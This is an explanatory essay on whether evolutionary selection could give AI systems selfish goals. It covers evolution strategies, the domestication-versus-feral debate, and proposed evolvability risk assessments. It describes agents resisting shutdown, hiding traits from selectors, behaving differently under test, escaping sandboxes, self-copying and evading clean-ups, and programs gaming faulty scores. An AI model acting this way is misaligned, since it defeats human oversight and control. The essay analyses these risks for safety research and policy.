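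*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a way of making random changes that takes less computation. It multiplies two thin matrices to make the noise, instead of drawing a random number for every weight. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights would normally need nearly 17 million random numbers per copy, but the thinnest version needs only 8,192. Each copy's change is very restricted, but adding many of these changes together removes the restriction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the restriction increases the random error in the update by only 0.098%, under a simplified model. Their variant, which tests each random direction once instead of twice, did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons when both were given the same time.

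### When every copy is worse than its parent

Thirty copies can be enough to improve a model with billions of weights because none of them has to be better than the parent. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on Sudoku and Countdown. For most of the training, nearly all the copies scored below their parent, yet the parent kept improving.

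An example with two weights shows how this can happen. The score is −(θ0² + θ1²), so the best possible score is 0, at [0, 0]. The parent is at [1, 0], and each copy moves three units in a different direction.

| Model | Position | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | [1, 0] | −1 | – |
| Copy moved right | [4, 0] | −16 | −1.41 |
| Copy moved left | [−2, 0] | −4 | 1.41 |
| Copy moved up | [1, 3] | −10 | 0 |
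| Copy moved down | [1, −3] | −10 | 0 |

All four copies score worse than the parent because they moved too far. But moving left lowered the score less than moving right, so the update moves the parent left. With α = 0.5, the parent moves to about [0.65, 0] and its score rises to −0.42. If the best copy had replaced the parent, the score would have fallen to −4.

Averaging also reduces the noise. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified model, with d weights and N copies, the part of the update at right angles to the gradient is √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the part along it. For 7 billion weights, that is about 84,000 times with a single copy and 15,000 times with 30. The update can still work because most of those sideways changes have little effect on the score. When the researchers instead took a small step towards the best of the 30 copies, the model improved, but less than with the weighted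 average.

Pretraining does not fully explain why so few copies are enough, because Dailey and colleagues also trained a small image classifier from random weights with only 16 copies. But that network had only 60,000 weights, so the result does not show that so few copies could train a large language model from scratch.

### Language models that propose the changes

Selection also takes less computation if fewer of the variations are useless. Most random changes to a computer program break it, whereas a language model can propose changes that a programmer might try. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs, automatic tests score them, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969.

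The Darwin Gödel Machine, which also uses a language model to make its changes, improved greatly in only 80 rounds. Eighty random edits would almost certainly not have produced a better coding agent.

Models can also learn to propose better changes. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit the instructions and notes in its own prompt, and rewarded each edit by how much it improved later answers. On database queries and general questions, its edits helped more than those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to program search, using 30,445 training examples from earlier evolutionary runs on 355 tasks.

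### Whether selection still supplies the goals

Selection can determine an agent's goals even when learning within a lifetime uses most of the computation, so selection's share of computation is a poor measure of its influence on goals. Ackley and Littman's creatures, for example, learned from reward networks that selection had shaped. Evolution similarly shaped which experiences animals find pleasant or painful.

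Pretraining changes this more, because the model already has tendencies learned from human text. TerraLingua's agents, for example, tried to survive even without instructions to do so. Selection on such a model may strengthen or redirect an existing tendency instead of creating a goal.

Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence that evolution strategies make modest adjustments to a model. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers and measured how far its output probabilities moved from the original model's. At similar rewards of 0.92 and 0.91, the shift was 0.81 with evolution strategies and 1.59 with GRPO. Models trained with GRPO also sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not, possibly because the method favours behaviour that still scores well after small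 random changes to the weights. The experiment covered only one simple task with four runs per setting, and GenProg's file-deleting programs show that selection can also favour programs that exploit a faulty score.

This method also may not count as evolution by selection. Successful programs in the corridor example left copies, but here none of the 30 copies survives. The parent also moves away from the below-average copies, which has no close equivalent in biological inheritance. Kaya and Hashemi show that for a simple quadratic score, EGGROLL's average update is exactly the gradient. The success of evolution strategies is therefore better evidence for a low-compute substitute for gradient training than for what competition among whole agents can create. Designers also still supply the reward.

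When language models propose the changes, whether selection helps determine what a system learns to pursue depends on what is being changed. AlphaEvolve changes programs that are judged by a fixed score, so selection finds new methods for achieving the same goal. Habitats changes the rewards, so selection helps determine what its policies learn to pursue, though it can keep only rewards that the language model proposes.

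The methods that need the least computation start with knowledge from people or earlier training, and that knowledge comes with preferences. Selection would play a much larger part in creating goals if the population started with inherited rewards and random networks, but most of the savings in computation would be lost.

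## Who controls reproduction

Suppose two versions of an AI agent do equally good work, but one stops when told to and the other sometimes keeps running. If people choose which version to copy, and they notice the difference, the one that sometimes keeps running will probably leave no descendants. If the agents copy themselves and people can only try to delete them, that version will leave more descendants than the other. Selection favours opposite traits in the two cases, even though variation and heredity are the same. Much of the dispute over whether evolution would give AI dangerous goals is about which case real AI development resembles, and how easily copying controlled by people could turn into agents copying themselves.

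### Competition between developers

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often to others' detriment, whatever the agent intends. An AI that automates someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human being. Selfish behaviour doesn't always involve self-preservation or power-seeking, because an agent may spread its information better by sacrificing itself for similar agents or by giving up resources to create offspring. So even if Hendrycks is right about selfish behaviour, the agents won't necessarily aim at survival or power.

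In support of the second premise, Hendrycks argues that AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions:

- Variation: Users will want agents for different purposes, and groups of varied models tend to make better decisions than a single one.
- Retention: Developers usually build new systems from old ones. Even training from scratch reuses earlier designs and data, and agents can imitate each other.
- Differences in fitness: People adopt and copy some agents more than others. A useful agent spreads, but so may one that only seems useful or that is inconvenient to switch off.

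These conditions are easy to meet, and even the ten corridor programs met them. The argument also depends on selection being strong and favouring traits people don't want. Hendrycks expects competition to bring about both. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a company that uses the second may outperform its rivals. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers have given up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition favours selfishness. Opacity would, however, make selfish traits harder to notice.

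Altruism is also common in nature, so the first premise needs a reason why AIs would not evolve to help people. Hendrycks argues that the usual explanations of altruism fail here. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Kin selection favours helping those who carry similar information, and people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection would favour groups that include people only if the people were useful to the group. Moral reasoning would protect people only if it can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. These arguments are fairly convincing for AIs that no longer need people, but while people still choose which AIs to run, pleasing them is a good way for an AI to spread.

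Hendrycks doubts that this choice gives much protection. A developer who breeds out selfishness may lose to one who doesn't, and people who depend on an agent may be unable to withdraw it. People mostly select what keeps them competitive, so Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. On this view, anyone who considers natural selection negligible has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that they will not compete much.

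### Domestication

Strong selection can also favour harmless traits. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with dogs in *The Selfish Machine?*. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression. When a dog threatened people, they often killed it or kept it from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolf evolution does, yet it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness.

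Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development also meets the conditions. They object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He first uses a broad definition, which includes selection by people, to show that AIs will evolve. He then predicts that they will become selfish based on what happened in nature, where nobody was doing the selecting.

To keep the two apart, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways in which populations can resemble or differ from textbook cases of natural selection. Populations close to those cases are "paradigmatic", and more distant ones are "marginal". One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features instead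 of luck. Boudry and Friederich find that AI development differs from paradigmatic evolution in several respects:

| | Paradigmatic evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation and recombination | Partly engineers who can predict some of the effects |
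| What decides who reproduces | Survival and reproduction in the surroundings | People with purposes of their own |

They consider the last row the most important because whoever does the selecting determines what spreads, even if the changes are random. Biologists likewise usually judge domestication by whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own go feral.

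The first three rows matter less than one might expect from the framework. Borrowing from competitors and redesigning whole systems make AI development less like biology, but they would also help a harmful trait spread quickly if selection favoured it.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results of selection depend on what the selectors want, and that most selectors don't want AI that seeks power.

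Selectors can sometimes get what they want in a competitive market, including greater safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators punished unsafe airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over time. But plane crashes are easy to notice, while an AI that misleads its users slightly, or makes itself slightly harder to replace, could spread for years before anyone objected. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than a reactor and can fail in many more ways.

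An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits. One reply is that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to behave differently during a test, show that something like this can happen without any prior aim. But those organisms copied themselves and Ofria could only remove the ones that failed, so their reproduction kept favouring any trick that got them past the test. That pressure is much weaker when people do all the copying.

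Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would probably evolve to seek dominance and to resist being switched off, but only if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for many generations.

AIs could also come to control their own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AIs outside human control would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Lo and Zhao trace this idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected such evolution to be far faster than biological evolution. AIs that chose their own successors would presumably choose ones that suited their current goals. If training had given them the wrong goal, as it did the CoinRun agent, they might deliberately pass it on.

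### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. *Evolvable AI* predicts that ecosystems will produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation even among very simple systems, as Tierra did.

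This nearly matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also agree that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, and that today's self-improving systems mostly remain in sandboxes under human oversight. They are less confident that breeders can stay in control, and they describe several ways of losing it.

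Selecting AI systems for ability may weaken people's control over their reproduction. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Producing more milk, for example, doesn't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

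Control can also pass to people who select for something else. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in the PNAS paper that a company may select for docility, while downstream platforms select for engagement and attackers for the ability to cause damage (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) describe a third route, in which deceptive agents may gain leverage over people and use it to expand their abilities. If the agents became able to copy themselves with heritable variation, an ecosystem could form without anyone deciding to create one.

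An ecosystem would be hard to shut down, because an incomplete attempt selects for copies that evade it. Suppose a million AI copies are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them have a heritable trait that helps them avoid detection. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The evasive copies' share rises from 0.01% to 0.9% after one clean-up, 45% after two and 99% after three. If each clean-up removed only half the ordinary copies and still 10% of the evasive ones, the evasive copies would need 16 rounds to become a majority. A thorough but incomplete clean-up selects for evasion faster than a weak one, just as heavy use of antibiotics promotes resistance.

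The example depends on the survivors having time to multiply and on the defenders never learning to detect the trick. If the defenders repeated the first clean-up immediately, only about 100 of the 10,000 or so ordinary survivors would remain, along with about 80 evasive copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that people need complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. The example doesn't support such a strong demand, because removing copies faster than they multiply would also be enough.

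### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS then published a commentary by Boudry that condensed the essay about brooms, along with the authors' reply. Boudry continued the argument in another essay.

Researchers disagree about whether selection by many separate users still counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when countless users copy and alter open models, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that most crops and dog breeds came from thousands of separate breeders, often with no overall plan. On this view, because people want different things, their choices should make AIs more varied, and a general trend towards selfishness is less likely. Even people who select AIs for cyberattacks are pursuing human aims, much as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive.

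This is a good reply if the breeders' preferences are independent. Differences between users' preferences tend to cancel out, but traits that help an agent with every user accumulate. Users who want a coding assistant and users who want a companion have little in common, yet both may keep an agent longer if it is hard to replace. That trait can spread even if no user wants it. Tobacco is an awkward example for Boudry because it shows that selection by people can harm the people doing the selecting.

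Boudry answers the worry about cognitive ability by pointing to chess engines, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay the best humans but are no harder to control than before. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of the same essay, describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish creatures, whereas the idea that intelligent systems will seek survival because it helps with almost any goal rests on contested assumptions.

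The chess example refutes the claim that any increase in ability brings a desire for power, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that act in the wider world. A chess engine can only make chess moves, so resisting its operators could never have raised its score. An agent with access to the internet and its own software has many more options. Readers commenting on Boudry's later essay mention a system running on OpenAI models that broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident did not involve evolution, but a chess engine could not have taken those actions. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' site, also notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, so domestication offers no precedent for doing so.

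Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" refers to persistent drives in evolved creatures, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, but only to narrow targets that depend on context in digital systems. Boudry argues that these systems have no aims beyond what people have programmed into them, and cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive.

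The distinction is useful, but both claims are too strong. Nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to run past the coin to the end of the level, and population-based training does select whole agents. In Capture the Flag, however, an agent could avoid replacement only by playing better, so selection did not favor resistance to being replaced. Boudry's conclusion therefore seems right for that system, even though its training selected whole agents.

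The two sides also disagree about tests that measure only behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex systems will be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge what a system does without understanding why. Such tests can miss rare failures. An agent that fails catastrophically in one task out of a million has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests in a trial, but it would fail about 100 times over 100 million tasks in ordinary use.

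Boudry concedes that this is a risk but says the same was true of all breeding until recently, because breeders knew nothing about genes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. The comparison shows that people can domesticate things they don't understand. But a bad potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers can grow it, while a company can install millions of copies of an AI in a day, all with the same flaw. Unlike potatoes, some AI systems may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

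How much caution the uncertainty justifies depends partly on values. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures". They say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. In Boudry's account, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID caused far more often. Boudry accepts that a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes may be reasonable.

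The Rio wording gives Müller and colleagues less support than they need, because deciding whether a measure is cost-effective requires some estimate of the risk. The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks some will probably get loose eventually anyway.

They disagree about how close that is. Müller and colleagues cite reports that current models have already copied themselves without permission, though they say this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Their original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID came from a lineage that had evolved under selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have been under human control throughout. Müller and colleagues answered that they meant that people already knew before 2020 how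 new diseases could emerge, and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

They also differ about what feral AI would do. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that a successful replicator would eventually divert resources people need. Whether feral AIs would be more like parasites or competitors depends on whether they still need people. As long as people run the power stations and data centres, an AI that wiped them out would not survive either. A competitor that could maintain its own hardware would not have that limit, and Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction.

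### Measuring evolvability

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to regulate unless inspectors can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS later that July, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
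- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, whether on benchmarks, in the market or at evading controls.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computing or robots.

The properties are most useful when considered together. The Capture the Flag population had inheritance, variation and selection, but no agent could start a copy of itself or reach anything outside the game. Programs in Tierra had the same three properties and could also copy themselves, but only within the simulated computer. A system with all five properties would have what it needs to form an ecosystem.

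Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and similar components. They would also allow release only under strict conditions, including no unsupervised self-deployment, no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Records this broad are sensible because an agent can inherit a trait without inheriting weights. Controlling copying may not be enough to prevent evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce. If so, long-lived agents that modify themselves could evolve without breaking a ban on copying.

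Lineage records could help settle a factual disagreement over whether people's choices favour controllable AI. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Hendrycks points to the loss of transparency. Both trends could be real, since a model can behave better while becoming harder to understand. A more direct test would compare versions of open models that are equally capable but differ in how readily they accept correction. If unrelated users consistently derived more models from the less controllable versions, having many breeders would offer little protection.

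Researchers could also test whether selection for ability erodes control. They could breed agents in a sealed environment where the agents can interfere with their own off switch, score them only on their work, and measure how often each generation stops on command. A steady decline in obedience would show that the chess example does not extend to agents with more options. If obedience stayed level while ability rose, Boudry's position would be much stronger, at least for that kind of agent and range of ability.

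A third factual question is whether escaped agents could sustain themselves. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. At 0.6, one escaped agent leads to an average of 2.5 copies in total, including itself, and the lineage dies out. At 1.2, the expected number of copies grows by 20% per generation and is 38 times as large after 20 generations. The danger begins somewhat below 1, because a slowly dying lineage may still have time to produce a variant that spreads faster.
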